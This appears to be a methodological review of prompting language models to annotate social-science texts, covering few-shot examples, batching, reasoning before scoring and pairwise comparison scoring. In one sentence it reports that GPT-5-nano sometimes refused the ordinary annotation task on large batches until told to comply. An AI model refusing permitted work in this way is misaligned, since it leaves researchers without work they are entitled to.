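Automatic prompt optimizers search for good examples by trial and error. *Navigating the Prompt Space* (Gunes, Florczak and Yildirim, 2026) describes how this works in DSPy, a framework that Khattab and colleagues introduced in 2023. The user defines the input and output, supplies labelled texts, and chooses a measure of success and a search method. A simple method draws several random sets of examples, builds a prompt from each, tests each prompt on a separate group of labelled texts, and keeps the set with the best result. Some methods first have the model label the candidate texts and keep only those it labels correctly. MIPRO, one of DSPy's optimizers, searches over instructions and examples together.

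The winning set of examples scores highest partly by luck. Suppose 20 sets all have a true accuracy of 80%, and the software tests each on a different group of 100 texts. The standard error of each measured accuracy is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 100) = 4 percentage points, and the best of the 20 will appear, on average, to be about 87% accurate. Only a test on held-out texts gives an unbiased estimate. Gunes and colleagues add that DSPy may be too technical for many social scientists, who may also prefer to choose the prompt's content themselves.

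### Descriptions, notes and examples compared

Gunes and colleagues separated the effect of examples from that of other additions by switching three prompt components on and off in every combination: label descriptions, short notes on handling particular cases, and examples. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, both from 2024, sorted titles of US Congress bills into 21 policy topics, plus a class for bills that concern one person. They also judged whether survey answers about the country's most important problem were emotional or neutral. The bills prompt had two or three example titles per topic, and the survey prompt had three neutral answers and six emotional ones. The table gives weighted F1 with one text per request.

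| Added to the basic prompt | Bills, GPT-4o | Bills, Gemini | Survey, GPT-4o | Survey, Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.702 | 0.711 | 0.745 | 0.494 |
| Examples | 0.705 | 0.727 | 0.894 | 0.770 |
| Notes | 0.732 | 0.747 | 0.809 | 0.671 |
| Descriptions | 0.753 | 0.757 | 0.885 | 0.733 |
| Notes and examples | 0.726 | 0.750 | 0.879 | 0.755 |
| Descriptions and examples | 0.746 | 0.765 | 0.876 | 0.836 |
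| Descriptions and notes | 0.756 | 0.777 | 0.877 | 0.804 |
| All three | 0.761 | 0.773 | 0.883 | 0.891 |

Most of the improvement in each task came from a single addition to the prompt, but the addition differed between tasks. For bills it was the descriptions, which raised F1 by about 0.05. Adding examples changed GPT-4o's F1 by at most 0.014. Across all combinations and batch sizes, its F1 rose in 7 of 20 comparisons, fell in 10 and stayed the same in 3. Such small differences could easily be chance, because the models' answers varied between identical requests even at temperature zero. The models may also have seen the bill titles and their topics in training, since these have been public for years, and so had less to learn from examples.

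For the survey answers, examples were the best single addition. With the basic prompt, Gemini's accuracy was only 49%. Labelling every answer neutral would have scored about 75%, based on the researchers' estimate of the share of neutral answers. Under the prompt's definition, an answer is emotional if it contains an emotionally loaded word or phrase, such as "love". One example labelled emotional is a complaint about homelessness, water and pollution that uses the words "it's bad". It shows that such wording counts as emotional, which the definition alone probably would not make clear. GPT-4o did best with examples alone and slightly worse with all three components. Gemini did best with all three, although adding only the notes to the examples lowered its F1 slightly.

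Adding examples can also hurt performance on one topic while barely changing the overall score. In requests with 1,000 bill titles, adding examples to GPT-4o's basic prompt lowered weighted F1 only from 0.711 to 0.698, but recall for macroeconomics, the share of bills on that topic that the model identified, fell from 0.75 to 0.16. The choice of examples may have led GPT-4o to assign tax bills to other topics. Both macroeconomics examples concerned federal budget limits, and both domestic commerce examples were bills to amend the tax code, although the codebook places tax policy under macroeconomics. F1 for macroeconomics fell from 0.53 with the basic prompt to 0.26 with examples, then rose to 0.57 when the prompt also included the label descriptions, which mention tax policy.

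### How many texts to score per request

Scoring several texts in one request saves money because the instructions and examples appear only once. If they take up 2,000 tokens and each text takes 20, scoring texts one at a time requires 2,020 input tokens per text, while batches of ten require 220. *Researchers waste 80% of LLM annotation costs* (2026) argues for batching and tests it on eight newer models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. One of the eight, GPT-5-nano, sometimes refused the task when batches were large, until the researchers added an instruction to comply.

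Batching changes the labels as well as the cost. In the tests by Gunes and colleagues, it changed the results for survey answers as much as the content of the prompt did:

| Prompt and model | 1 answer | 10 answers | 100 answers | 300 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic, Gemini | 0.494 | 0.767 | 0.875 | 0.882 |
| All three components, Gemini | 0.891 | 0.909 | 0.895 | 0.834 |
| Basic, GPT-4o | 0.745 | 0.785 | 0.817 | 0.825 |
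| Descriptions only, GPT-4o | 0.885 | 0.840 | 0.800 | 0.796 |

The other answers in a batch probably work like examples without labels. A flat complaint, for instance, looks emotional on its own but neutral next to an angry one. The model's earlier labels also become part of its input, so an early mistake can influence later answers. A detailed prompt makes the comparison between answers less necessary, and large batches can make the labels worse. When Gemini labelled bill titles using descriptions alone, its F1 fell from 0.757 for single titles to 0.693 for batches of 1,000. Researchers who use batches should shuffle the texts first, because otherwise differences between batches could look like differences between the groups or years the texts come from.

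### Deliberation quality with up to 100 examples

Complex scales may need more than a handful of examples. In *Towards Qualitative Measurement at Scale*, Bosley (2025) had models from OpenAI and Google score political speeches on the Discourse Quality Index, a codebook for judging how well people deliberate on seven dimensions, such as how well a speaker justifies a demand and how respectfully they treat counterarguments. Accuracy improved markedly with the first few examples and levelled off at about 25–50.

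An earlier working paper, Bosley (2024), gives more detail for an older set of models. It used about 1,000 speeches from the US Congress and held out a fifth for testing. The prompts contained the codebook, the preceding speeches in the debate and between 0 and 100 random examples. Without examples, GPT-4o's scores were off by about 0.67 points on average, and those of Claude 3 Haiku and DeepSeek Coder 2 by just under 1. DeepSeek's error fell to about 0.43 with 25 examples, and the other two models got close to that with 50, so the two cheaper models caught up with the more expensive GPT-4o. Every prompt required reasoning before each score, so the examples helped in addition to the reasoning.

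More examples helped on only some dimensions. DeepSeek's error on the level of justification rose with the number of examples, as did GPT-4o's on the content of justification. The overall average also makes the models look more accurate than they are, because it includes whether the speaker could participate normally, a score of 0 or 1 that they nearly always got right. The working paper treats an average error of 1 as roughly equal to a good human coder's, but average error has no fixed conversion to a chance-corrected measure such as Krippendorff's alpha. The published version uses standard reliability measures and still finds the models comparable to human annotators.

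Random examples improved Bosley's results but worsened those of Mishra and colleagues. The difference in tasks may explain this. Each of Bosley's example speeches shows how the coders used all seven scales, whereas eight random examples in the Mishra study can cover at most eight of the 49 policy categories. Bosley also split the data by speech, and the speeches came from only a few dozen debates, so some examples probably came from the same debate as the speech being scored.

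### Examples in the prompt and examples for training

Ornstein and colleagues registered most of their prompts before the analysis, which prevented them from picking whichever prompt worked best. With six examples, GPT-3 correctly identified 88% of tweets about Supreme Court decisions as positive or negative, compared with 64% for a model fine-tuned on other tweets. With a single example, GPT-3 rated the tone of 935 political advertisements, and its ratings correlated with those of experts as strongly as crowd workers' did. Its scores for British party manifestos had correlations with expert scores of 0.92 on an economic scale and 0.80 on a social scale.

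These results show that few-shot prompts can work well, but not how much the examples contributed, because the study didn't test the prompts without them. The tweet prompts also explained the rulings, which may have mattered more than the examples, since a reader can't tell that a tweet such as "Way to go SCOTUS!" is sarcastic without knowing what the Court decided. GPT-4 did slightly worse than GPT-3 on the tweets. For more than 70% of them, it gave a single label a probability above 99%, so weighting the score by probability would add little. OpenAI withdrew the GPT-3 models in January 2024, so nobody can repeat the analysis exactly.

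Labelled texts can be more useful as training data than as examples in a prompt. *Comparing BERT Sentence-Pair Classification and Few-Shot LLM Prompting* (Adam, Maier and Kogler, 2026) classified sentences in Austrian climate news as describing threats, solutions, both or neither. Llama 4 Maverick, an open model from 2025, received detailed rules, the whole article and eight explained examples, and reached an F1 of 0.78 on both threats and solutions. A small German BERT model, fine-tuned on more than 4,000 sentences for threats and 6,500 for solutions, reached 0.83. Sentences from the same article could appear in both the training and the test data, which may have inflated BERT's result. The study also did not test Llama without examples, so it does not show how much the examples helped.

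Newer models have narrowed this gap but not closed it. *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science* (2026) compared 2026 models with results from 2023. Without examples in the prompt, the best new model beat GPT-4's 2023 scores on every task except two, but it trailed a fine-tuned model on 9 of 17 tasks.

### How examples go wrong

A model may copy the labels in the prompt instead of applying the codebook. Mishra and colleagues kept the same example texts and swapped two of their labels, such as "protest" and "rally". The predictions moved toward the swapped labels. Adding the written definitions weakened this effect but did not remove it.

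The frequencies of the labels can have a similar influence, but not always. In Gunes and colleagues' study, two-thirds of the survey examples were emotional, compared with about a quarter of the real answers, and accuracy still rose. In their notes for the survey task, they also told the model that about 75% of answers were neutral and asked it to aim for a similar share. A model cannot do this if it sees only one answer at a time. It can in a large batch, but the results may then reproduce the share given in the prompt and hide a real change in how emotional the answers are.

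Numerical examples may act as anchors. If the examples have scores of 0, 4 and 10, the model may return those numbers too often and make bunching worse. Researchers can test for this by scoring the same texts with two sets of examples, one with scores of 0, 4 and 10 and the other with 1, 5 and 9, and comparing how often each number appears. This is a better test than agreement with the reference scores, which doesn't reveal anchoring directly. In open-ended tasks, models can also borrow wording from the examples. *Scaling In, Not Up?* (2026) examines how examples shifted the themes that GPT-5 found in a scholarly footnote and the phrases it used for them, which the study calls "lexical echo".

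Examples are especially likely to conflict with the codebook after it has been revised. Mishra and colleagues tested whether models follow written definitions by attaching each definition to a different label. Without examples, Mistral-7B followed the new definitions for only 3–13% of texts, depending on the dataset, and kept to the labels' original meanings for 21–56%. It followed the new definitions substantially more often when given examples whose labels matched them. A researcher who changes a definition should therefore also relabel the examples. Some errors will persist anyway. *On the Limits of LLM Adaptability* (2026) analysed 47,672 errors that six open models made without additional guidance, and found that further prompting was less likely to correct an error the more confident the model had been in its wrong answer.

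Finally, examples can leak into the test data. Suppose a researcher takes 50 examples from a test set of 200 texts, and the model copies their labels correctly but gets only 80% of the others right. The reported accuracy will be (50 + 0.8 × 150) / 200 = 85%. The problem is worse if the software searches for similar examples, because for every test text in the pool it can retrieve that same text with its correct label. Thieffry and Martinc divided each dataset into five parts, took examples only from the four parts they weren't testing, and excluded any example identical to the target text. Near-duplicates, such as two versions of the same press release, can still leak unless the researcher keeps all texts from one source on the same side of the split.

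## Having the model reason before it scores

A chain-of-thought prompt has the model reason about a text before scoring it, whereas labelled examples show the model how people scored other texts. In one test, chain-of-thought prompting clearly improved GPT-4's use of a difficult codebook. Results for numerical ratings conflict, partly because researchers turned the model's output into a score in different ways.

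### Four arrangements

The table shows four ways to combine reasoning with a score. Each uses the earlier question about how much worry over money the rent answer expresses, and the outputs are invented.

| Arrangement | Possible output |
|---|---|
| Score, then explanation | Score: 7. Costs are rising and income is flat. |
| Required rationale field, then score | {"rationale": "Costs are rising and income is flat.", "score": 7} |
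| Free reasoning, then score | The rent went up "again", so this isn't the first increase, and pay hasn't kept up. That suggests 7 or 8. But the writer mentions no debt or missed payment, so 7 is too high. Score: 6 |
| Hidden reasoning of a reasoning model | Score: 6 |

Let x be the prompt and the text, s the score and r the written reasoning. A model produces s and r with probability P(s | x) × P(r | x, s) if it writes the score first, and P(r | x) × P(s | x, r) if it reasons first. When the score comes first, it doesn't depend on r, so stopping the model right after the score wouldn't change the score. Asking for an explanation can still change the score, because the request is part of x.

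Both baseball prompts from Hong and colleagues put the score first. Some prompts leave the order of score and reasoning unclear. *LLM-Assisted Content Analysis* (Chew, Bollenbacher and colleagues, 2023) told the model to decide on a code and explain its reasoning, then to print the code and the reason. If the model goes straight to the printing step, it writes the code before any reasoning.

A rationale field placed before the score can affect it, but the format may limit the reasoning. A field called "rationale" encourages a short, finished justification of a single conclusion. The free reasoning in the table first points to a 7 or 8 and then revises that estimate, but a one-sentence field leaves little room for such a revision. Free text can still be easy for software to read. In *Scalable Qualitative Coding with LLMs*, Dunivin (2024) had GPT-4 justify its decision in ordinary prose and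 then list the codes after a fixed tag that a script could find.

A reasoning model reasons before its visible answer begins, and providers often show users only a summary of that reasoning. If the prompt also requires a rationale field before the score, the model fills it in after the hidden reasoning, when it may already have chosen a score. The rationale may then do little more than justify that score.

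### When reasoning should help and when it may hurt

Reasoning should help most when applying the codebook takes several steps. Suppose only worry about the writer's own money counts, and the score can be at most 3 if the problem is over. A respondent writes, "They cut my hours in March and we nearly lost the flat, but I have a better job now." A model that scores immediately might give this an 8 because of the alarming words. A model that first checks whose money it is and then whether the problem is over should give it 3 or less. Reasoning could also help with conflicting evidence, because the model can note both sides before weighing them.

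Other judgments depend on an overall impression, which the model may get right before it writes any reasoning. For example, a fan who writes the invented comment "Great time as always, though parking took forty minutes and the hot dogs were cold" probably chose a high rating. But the two complaints are specific and easy to describe, while "great time as always" gives the model little to discuss. The model may therefore write mostly about the complaints and give a lower score, which would worsen the negative bias that GPT-4.1 showed on the baseball surveys. *Mind your step (by step)*, a 2024 study by Ryan Liu and colleagues, found that chain-of-thought prompts can lower models' performance on tasks where thinking also makes people do worse.

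### The first tests, on ChatGPT in 2023

The early evidence comes from GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT. Chiang and Lee (2023), in *A Closer Look into Automatic Evaluation Using Large Language Models*, had it rate computer-written news summaries and conversational replies. Each dataset has human ratings for four qualities, such as coherence. They sampled 20 outputs for each text and averaged the scores. The table gives Pearson correlations with the human ratings, averaged over the four qualities.

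| Prompt | Summaries | Replies |
|---|---|---|
| "Score only" | 0.35 | 0.44 |
| Free answer | 0.43 | 0.54 |
| Score, then explanation | 0.50 | 0.54 |
| Analysis, then score | 0.52 | 0.60 |

More than half of the improvement from the top row to the bottom row came without any written reasoning. In the free-answer version, the prompt asked how coherent or fluent the text was, and ChatGPT mostly replied with a bare number. Just removing the words "score only" changed the numbers it gave. Asking for an explanation after the score raised the correlation further for summaries but not for replies. Chiang and Lee suggest that a model asked to explain its rating gives one that is easier to explain, and that such ratings tend to be closer to human ratings.

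The extra benefit of reasoning first is less certain. Reasoning first gave a higher Pearson correlation than explaining afterwards for seven of the eight qualities. But for summaries, the average Kendall correlation, which compares rankings, was 0.36 with either order. Chiang and Lee found neither order significantly better and recommended asking the model either to reason first or to explain afterwards.

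They also tested "auto chain-of-thought", in which the model writes a list of evaluation steps from the instructions, and those steps then go into the prompt. Despite its name, the method involves no reasoning about individual texts. It improved the ratings for three qualities of the summaries, worsened them for the fourth, and gave no consistent benefit for replies.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2023) got a less favourable result with a slightly older version of GPT-3.5 in *Exploring the Use of Large Language Models for Reference-Free Text Quality Evaluation*. The model rated 1,000 short machine-written stories from 0 to 100. Giving reasons before the score lowered the Spearman correlation with human ratings from 0.499 to 0.472. The researchers noticed that ChatGPT's reasons were mostly negative and similar from story to story. They think the scores then followed these reasons more than the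 stories, which made the scores lower and closer together.

That comparison changed the sampling method as well as the prompt. The software always took the most probable token for the prompt without reasoning, but drew five random outputs and averaged their scores for the prompt with reasoning. When Chen and colleagues also used random sampling for the prompt without reasoning, its Spearman correlation was 0.476, almost the same as with reasoning, and its Pearson correlation was 0.490, against 0.508 with reasoning. Most of the reported loss may therefore have come from the change in sampling.

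### GPT-4 and a difficult codebook

Dunivin tested reasoning on a task closer to ordinary social science. The texts were passages from the *New York Times*, 94 words long on average, that mention W.E.B. Du Bois, the American scholar and activist. Nine codes covered how each passage portrays him and who invokes his legacy. GPT-4 received the definition of one code at a time, without examples, and decided whether that code applied, with or without first writing a rationale. The table gives Cohen's kappa against human labels for 111 passages.

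| Code | Passages with the code | Without rationale | With rationale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scholar | 27 | 0.52 | 0.61 |
| Activist | 23 | 0.65 | 0.81 |
| Monumental memorialization | 13 | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| Mention of scholarly work | 24 | 0.69 | 0.71 |
| Social/political advocacy | 51 | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| Coalition building | 9 | 0.44 | 0.60 |
| Out of the mouth of academics | 30 | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| Out of the mouth of activists | 11 | 0.09 | 0.30 |
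| Collective synecdoche | 26 | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| Mean | 24 | 0.59 | 0.68 |

Agreement rose by 0.09 or more on five codes and hardly changed on the other four. The complexity of the rules doesn't explain the difference well. The definition of social and political advocacy is long and has an exception for passages that merely list Du Bois beside other activists, yet agreement rose by only 0.04. The two "out of the mouth" codes require the same kind of judgment about who is speaking, but only one of them improved.

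Some of these differences depend on very few passages. For a code that applies to nine passages out of 111, correcting about three mistakes can raise kappa from 0.45 to 0.60. The average over nine codes is more reliable than any single row. But the comparison also favoured the prompts with a rationale, because both versions used definitions that Dunivin had revised to correct misreadings found in GPT-4's rationales.

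The benefit was larger when GPT-4 applied all nine codes at once. Mean kappa rose from 0.46 to 0.60, about the level it reached without a rationale when it applied one code at a time. Splitting up the codebook and asking for reasons may partly solve the same problem, the difficulty of applying many rules at once, although doing both gave the best result. GPT-3.5 gained less, from 0.29 to 0.34. The published version of the study, Dunivin (2025), *Scaling hermeneutics*, reports the same averages for GPT-4. Both versions tested only these two models.

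### How reasoning narrows the probabilities

Reasoning can also remove information from a score. Before a model writes anything, its probabilities may be spread over several scale points. Once it has written a reason such as "the writer mentions no debt", one number usually follows and gets nearly all of the probability. The invented example below compares the rent answer with "Food and petrol both cost more now".

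| | Rent answer | Food and petrol answer |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities without reasoning | 6: 0.50, 7: 0.30, 8: 0.20 | 5: 0.30, 6: 0.60, 7: 0.10 |
| Most likely score | 6 | 6 |
| Probability-weighted score | 6.7 | 5.8 |
| Probabilities after reasoning | 6: 0.97, 7: 0.03 | 5: 0.02, 6: 0.98 |
| Most likely score | 6 | 6 |
| Probability-weighted score | 6.03 | 5.98 |

The printed scores are tied in both cases. Without reasoning, weighting by probability breaks the tie by 0.9 points. After reasoning, the difference is only 0.05 points, which a small change in the wording could reverse.

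Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) measured this effect in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, using scores from 1 to 9 for chatbot answers. They compared four models from 2023 and 2024 with and without a brief explanation before the score. In GPT-4o's direct scores on one benchmark, the explanation reduced the average standard deviation of the probabilities from about 0.8 points to 0.3. The next table shows how often each model gave the higher score to the answer people preferred, with a tie counted as half. The figures cover 2,985 pairs from RewardBench, a collection of answers labelled by preference.

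| Model | Printed score, with reasoning | Printed score, without | Weighted score, with reasoning | Weighted score, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85.1% | 84.0% | 87.4% | 88.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 69.6% | 72.2% | 72.7% | 79.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 60.4% | 62.7% | 63.8% | 72.1% |
| Prometheus-2-7B | 64.3% | 66.0% | 64.6% | 75.2% |

Weighting improved every result, but it helped much more without reasoning. The three small models did best by far with a weighted score and no reasoning. Reasoning made little difference for GPT-4o. Its result was 0.6 percentage points worse with reasoning here, but on a second benchmark, MT-Bench, its weighted score did 0.4 points better with reasoning. The harm from reasoning was largely limited to scoring, since the small models often did better with reasoning when they had to name the better of two answers.

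Wang and colleagues tried one reasoning prompt per setting and followed a single line of reasoning for each text. This may explain part of the conflict with Chiang and Lee, who averaged 20 outputs. For a score S and a line of reasoning R, the total variance is

Var(S) = E[Var(S | R)] + Var(E[S | R])

The first part is the uncertainty left after one line of reasoning, which is almost zero in the example. The second is the variation between lines of reasoning, which can't be measured from a single run. If ten runs on the rent answer give a score of 6 five times, 7 three times and 8 twice, the average is again 6.7. Averaging several runs can therefore restore a finer score, but ten runs take ten times as much computation.

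The runs also have to differ, so the temperature should be above zero. Some variation remains even at zero. Vilhuber (2026), in *Randomness in large language models*, traces it to numerical rounding, unannounced model updates and the routing of requests inside a model. The paper recommends treating every output as a draw from a distribution.

### Reasoning models and texts that divide readers

Chiang and Lee, Dunivin, and Wang and colleagues tested models that reason only when a prompt tells them to. Their results may not apply to reasoning models, which often check and revise their reasoning before they answer. *From Generation to Judgment* (2024), a survey of research on models as judges, reports that longer reasoning significantly improves accuracy and fairness. In much of that research, models judge the quality of other models' answers, which may contain errors that careful checking can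 find. There are fewer such errors to find when a model scores a text for worry about money, and longer reasoning may just make one defensible reading look like the only one.

Reasoning before scoring can make a model's probabilities more extreme, which matters most for texts on which people disagree. Suppose six of ten coders call a post negative and four call it neutral, and a model gives "negative" a probability of 0.62 without reasoning and 0.98 with it. The model outputs the majority label either way, so its accuracy is the same. But the squared distance from the coders' share of 0.6 is 0.0004 without reasoning and 0.14 with it. A researcher who wants to know how divisive the posts are would lose that information. Wang and colleagues likewise found that when GPT-4o compared pairs of answers, its squared error was always lowest without reasoning.

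*Beyond Single-Point Judgment* (2025) addresses the problem by training models to reproduce the whole distribution of human ratings. *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026) instead looks for information inside the model that its printed score leaves out, using the same collection of news summaries as Chiang and Lee.

Agreement between models doesn't show that their reading of a divisive text is right. Weigle (2026), in *Nobody Truly Agrees on Sentiment*, compared sentiment ratings of 100 tweets from six people and three language models. The people agreed only fairly well with each other, while the models, Qwen3-32B, GPT-OSS-120B and Llama 4 Maverick, agreed substantially among themselves. Qwen3-32B and GPT-OSS-120B can reason before they answer, but the study didn't isolate the effect of reasoning. A smaller model trained on tweets matched the human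 ratings best.

Many current models let users switch reasoning off or limit it, so a researcher can test its effect on a particular codebook. The researcher should keep the prompt, texts and model the same, and report results separately for contested and uncontested texts. A small difference may be due to chance. Suppose the two settings give different labels for 30 of 200 texts, and the label given with reasoning is correct for 20 of those and the label given without it is correct for the other 10. Accuracy is five percentage points higher with reasoning, but chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven about one time in ten.

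Cost is another reason to run such a test. A model that writes 1,000 tokens of reasoning for each of 10,000 texts produces ten million tokens of reasoning, and providers generally charge for hidden reasoning as output.

### What the explanations are worth

A convincing explanation doesn't show how a model reached its score, because models can justify an answer they didn't work out. In *LLM Rationale Distillation for Spacecraft Mechanism Health Monitoring* (2026), a model received sensor readings with the correct diagnosis and had to justify that diagnosis as an engineer would, without revealing that it had been told the answer. The study calls the results "label-conditioned explanations rather than independent diagnoses" and uses them to train another model. An explanation written after a score also justifies an answer already given. Wang and colleagues point out that it depends on the score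 the model happened to choose and doesn't reflect the probabilities of the other scores.

Reasoning written before the score can influence the score but may not fully explain it. The model may have favored a 6 from the start and produced reasons to match. A researcher can check by changing a detail the reasoning relies on. For example, if the reason given for a 6 is that the writer's pay hasn't risen, the researcher can delete "and my pay did not" from the answer and have the model score it again. If the score is still 6, that clause probably mattered less than the reasoning implied.

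*LLMs for Reliable and Robust Emotion Annotations in Financial Corpora* (Brunner, 2026) compares a model's explanations across repeated runs. GPT-4o labeled the emotion in earnings calls, in which company managers discuss their results with investors, and explained every label. The study covered ten configurations that varied the temperature and whether the prompt described the sound of the speaker's voice. Within each configuration, explanations tended to be more consistent where the labels agreed, but the relationship was weak. Brunner also looked for similar patterns in Llama 3.3 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

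These results concern reliability, not validity, because the calls had no reference labels for emotion. Such labels would be hard to establish for this kind of text. In *SubjECTive-QA* (2024), three people rated answers from earnings calls on six subjective features, and all three chose the same rating only 49% of the time. Inconsistent explanations may still help a researcher decide which texts to read by hand.

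Explanations have been most useful for finding faults in a codebook. One of Dunivin's codes, called "Academic Repute", covered passages in which academics invoke Du Bois. In its rationales, GPT-4 kept looking for Du Bois's own standing as an academic instead. Rewriting the definition didn't help, but renaming the code "Out of the Mouth of Academics" improved the labels dramatically, even with the original definition. The rationales only suggested what was wrong, so the new labels were needed to check whether the change worked. Some revisions corrected the passages that had prompted them but caused errors in others, so a retest should include passages the model had already labelled correctly.

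## Turning comparisons between texts into scores

Labelled examples and written reasoning give a language model more to base a score on. In pairwise comparison, the language model instead chooses between two texts at a time, and a statistical model calculates scores from many of these choices. This takes far more requests than direct scoring, and the resulting scores have no natural zero.

### Why people compare more consistently than they rate

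The psychologist Louis Thurstone described the method in *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927) as a way to measure qualities that have no physical unit, such as the excellence of handwriting. A judge who compares the same two specimens on several occasions doesn't always prefer the same one, and Thurstone used this inconsistency to measure how far apart they are in quality. The distance is large if one specimen wins almost every time and zero if each wins half the time. In his simplest case, the perceived quality of every specimen varies from one occasion to the next with the same standard deviation σ. The distance is then √2 × x × σ, where x is the point on the standard normal curve that has the observed share of wins below it. For a share of 75%, x is 0.67 and the distance is about 0.95σ.

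Ratings add another source of disagreement, because people attach different numbers to the same impression. Suppose one coder gives two survey answers a 7 and a 4 for worry about money, and another gives them a 9 and a 6. The coders disagree about both numbers but agree about which answer shows more worry. *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (2014) reports experiments on a variety of tasks in which ratings often contained significantly more random error per judgment than comparisons. But a comparison has only two possible outcomes, so it provides less detail than a rating from 0 to 100. Comparison is better only when its error is low enough to make up for the lost detail.

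Carlson and Montgomery (2017), in *A Pairwise Comparison Framework for Fast, Flexible, and Reliable Human Coding*, applied the idea to political texts by having online workers compare pairs of advertisements for US Senate candidates and pairs of State Department reports on human rights. According to Licht and colleagues, scores from such comparisons measured the constructs more reliably than experts' direct ratings did. Licht and colleagues' own reference scores for negativity come from the workers' comparisons of 935 advertisements, about 20 per advertisement.

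Some of these advantages don't carry over to language models. A model that reads each text in a separate request doesn't get tired or change its standards as it goes. For models, the argument for comparison depends more on scores bunching together, since a model may be able to tell two texts apart side by side even if it would give both a 6.

### From choices to scores

A researcher chooses pairs of texts, asks the model about each pair in both orders, and records its choices or the probabilities behind them. The Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, then gives each text i a score zᵢ and assumes that

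P(i beats j) = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(zᵢ) + exp(zⱼ))

The odds that i beats j are therefore exp(zᵢ − zⱼ), so the difference between two scores is the natural logarithm of the odds. Suppose text A beats text B three times in four, and B beats text C equally often. Both odds are 3 to 1, so each gap in score is ln 3 ≈ 1.10. The gap between A and C is then about 2.20, which corresponds to odds of 9 to 1, so A should beat C 90% of the time. Thurstone's version gives 91%.

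With more texts, software looks for the scores that make the observed choices most probable. With these scores, each text's expected number of wins equals its actual number. The scores also depend on the opponents, so a text that wins half its comparisons against very worried answers scores higher than one that wins half against mild ones. *LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction* (Xiong, Walker and Jiang, 2026) cites a 2024 study by Liusie and colleagues that compared Bradley-Terry with each text's simple share of wins. The two methods did almost equally well when the model had compared every pair, but Bradley-Terry did slightly better when the model had compared only some.

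A text that wins every comparison has no best finite score, because raising its score always makes the data more probable. This happens easily with language models, whose choices vary less than people's. Xiong and colleagues kept scores finite by adding a small penalty for large ones. Recording the model's probabilities also helps. If the model gives "A" a probability of 0.9, the researcher can enter 0.9 of a win for A and 0.1 for B.

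The last step is to check how well the scores fit the comparisons. Three texts give three pairwise results but only two gaps between scores to estimate, which leaves one result to test the fit. Suppose that in 100 comparisons per pair, A beats B 75 times and B beats C 75 times, but A beats C only 60 times. The best-fitting gaps, about 0.49 each, predict that A beats B 62% of the time, B beats C 62% of the time and A beats C 73% of the time. Each prediction is off by about 13 percentage points. A single scale doesn't fit these choices, perhaps because the model judged different pairs by different standards. With many texts, a researcher can set aside some comparisons and see how well the scores predict them. Thurstone's *The Measurement of Value* calls its unit of measurement "frankly subjective" but points out that the method provides such checks of internal consistency.

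Even when a Bradley-Terry model fits the comparisons well, equal gaps between scores may not mean equal differences in the construct. In *Equally Often Noticed Differences*, Thurstone worked through an example with three specimens of increasing ambiguity. The middle specimen beat the worst 71% of the time and the best beat the middle one equally often, but one of these distances was one and a half times the other. Bradley-Terry would assign both pairs the same gap. Vague survey answers could distort a scale of worry in the same way.

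### The cost of comparing texts

The number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of texts. For n texts it is n(n − 1)/2, or 499,500 for 1,000 texts. Most studies compare only a sample of these pairs. If each text takes part in 20 comparisons, 1,000 texts need 1,000 × 20 / 2 = 10,000 pairs, because each pair includes two texts.

| Method for 1,000 texts | Requests, one order | Requests, both orders |
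|---|---|---|
| Direct scoring | 1,000 | – |
| 10 comparisons per text | 5,000 | 10,000 |
| 20 comparisons per text | 10,000 | 20,000 |
| All pairs | 499,500 | 999,000 |

Each comparison request also contains two texts. If the instructions take 300 tokens and a text takes 100, scoring 1,000 texts directly needs 400,000 input tokens, while 20 comparisons per text in both orders need ten million. Paying 25 times as much makes sense only if the scores are better, which depends partly on how the researcher calculates the direct scores.

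A sparse design works only if a chain of comparisons links every text to every other. If a researcher compares answers from 2025 only with each other, and does the same for 2026, there is no way to tell how the two groups relate. A small share of the possible pairs can be enough to link the texts firmly. One dataset that Licht and colleagues used has human comparisons of 38,348 pairs of statements from congressional hearings. These are 0.6% of the possible pairs among its 3,499 statements, but one would have to remove at least 17 statements before the rest split into separate groups. *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models* (2026) has models compare 1,271 arguments in 13,952 pairs, about 22 comparisons per argument, and takes the majority of three labels for each pair.

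Xiong and colleagues tested how many comparisons a model needs. Six open models, including Google's Gemma 4 31B, judged which of two medical exam questions more candidates would get wrong. The researchers used 667 questions from the US licensing exam for doctors and 528 from the exam for physician assistants, all with difficulty known from real candidates. Their software repeatedly paired a question with whichever eligible question had been in the fewest comparisons, until every question had at least 40 opponents. For the doctors' exam this came to 13,520 pairs, 6% of those possible. They then dropped comparisons at random and refitted the scores. The table gives Spearman correlations with the real difficulty for the best and the weakest of the six models.

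| Comparisons per question | Gemma 4 31B, doctors | Gemma 4 31B, assistants | Gemma 3 27B, doctors | Gemma 3 27B, assistants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.384 | 0.402 | 0.158 | 0.056 |
| 10 | 0.412 | 0.428 | 0.172 | 0.056 |
| 20 | 0.420 | 0.437 | 0.171 | 0.061 |
| 40 | 0.424 | 0.439 | 0.174 | 0.062 |

Most of the models reached about 95% of their final correlation with 10 to 15 comparisons per question. More comparisons reduce random error in the scores, but they can't correct a model's consistent errors about what makes a question hard, so Gemma 3 hardly improved. A researcher with a fixed budget should therefore try several models on a few hundred pairs before running more comparisons with one of them.

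Ten comparisons may still be too few to separate neighbouring texts. If a text meets k evenly matched opponents whose scores are already well known, the standard error of its score is about 2/√k, or 0.63 for 10 comparisons and 0.32 for 40. The gap of 1.10 between A and B would be hard to establish with 10 comparisons each, although the overall ranking of 1,000 texts might already be good.

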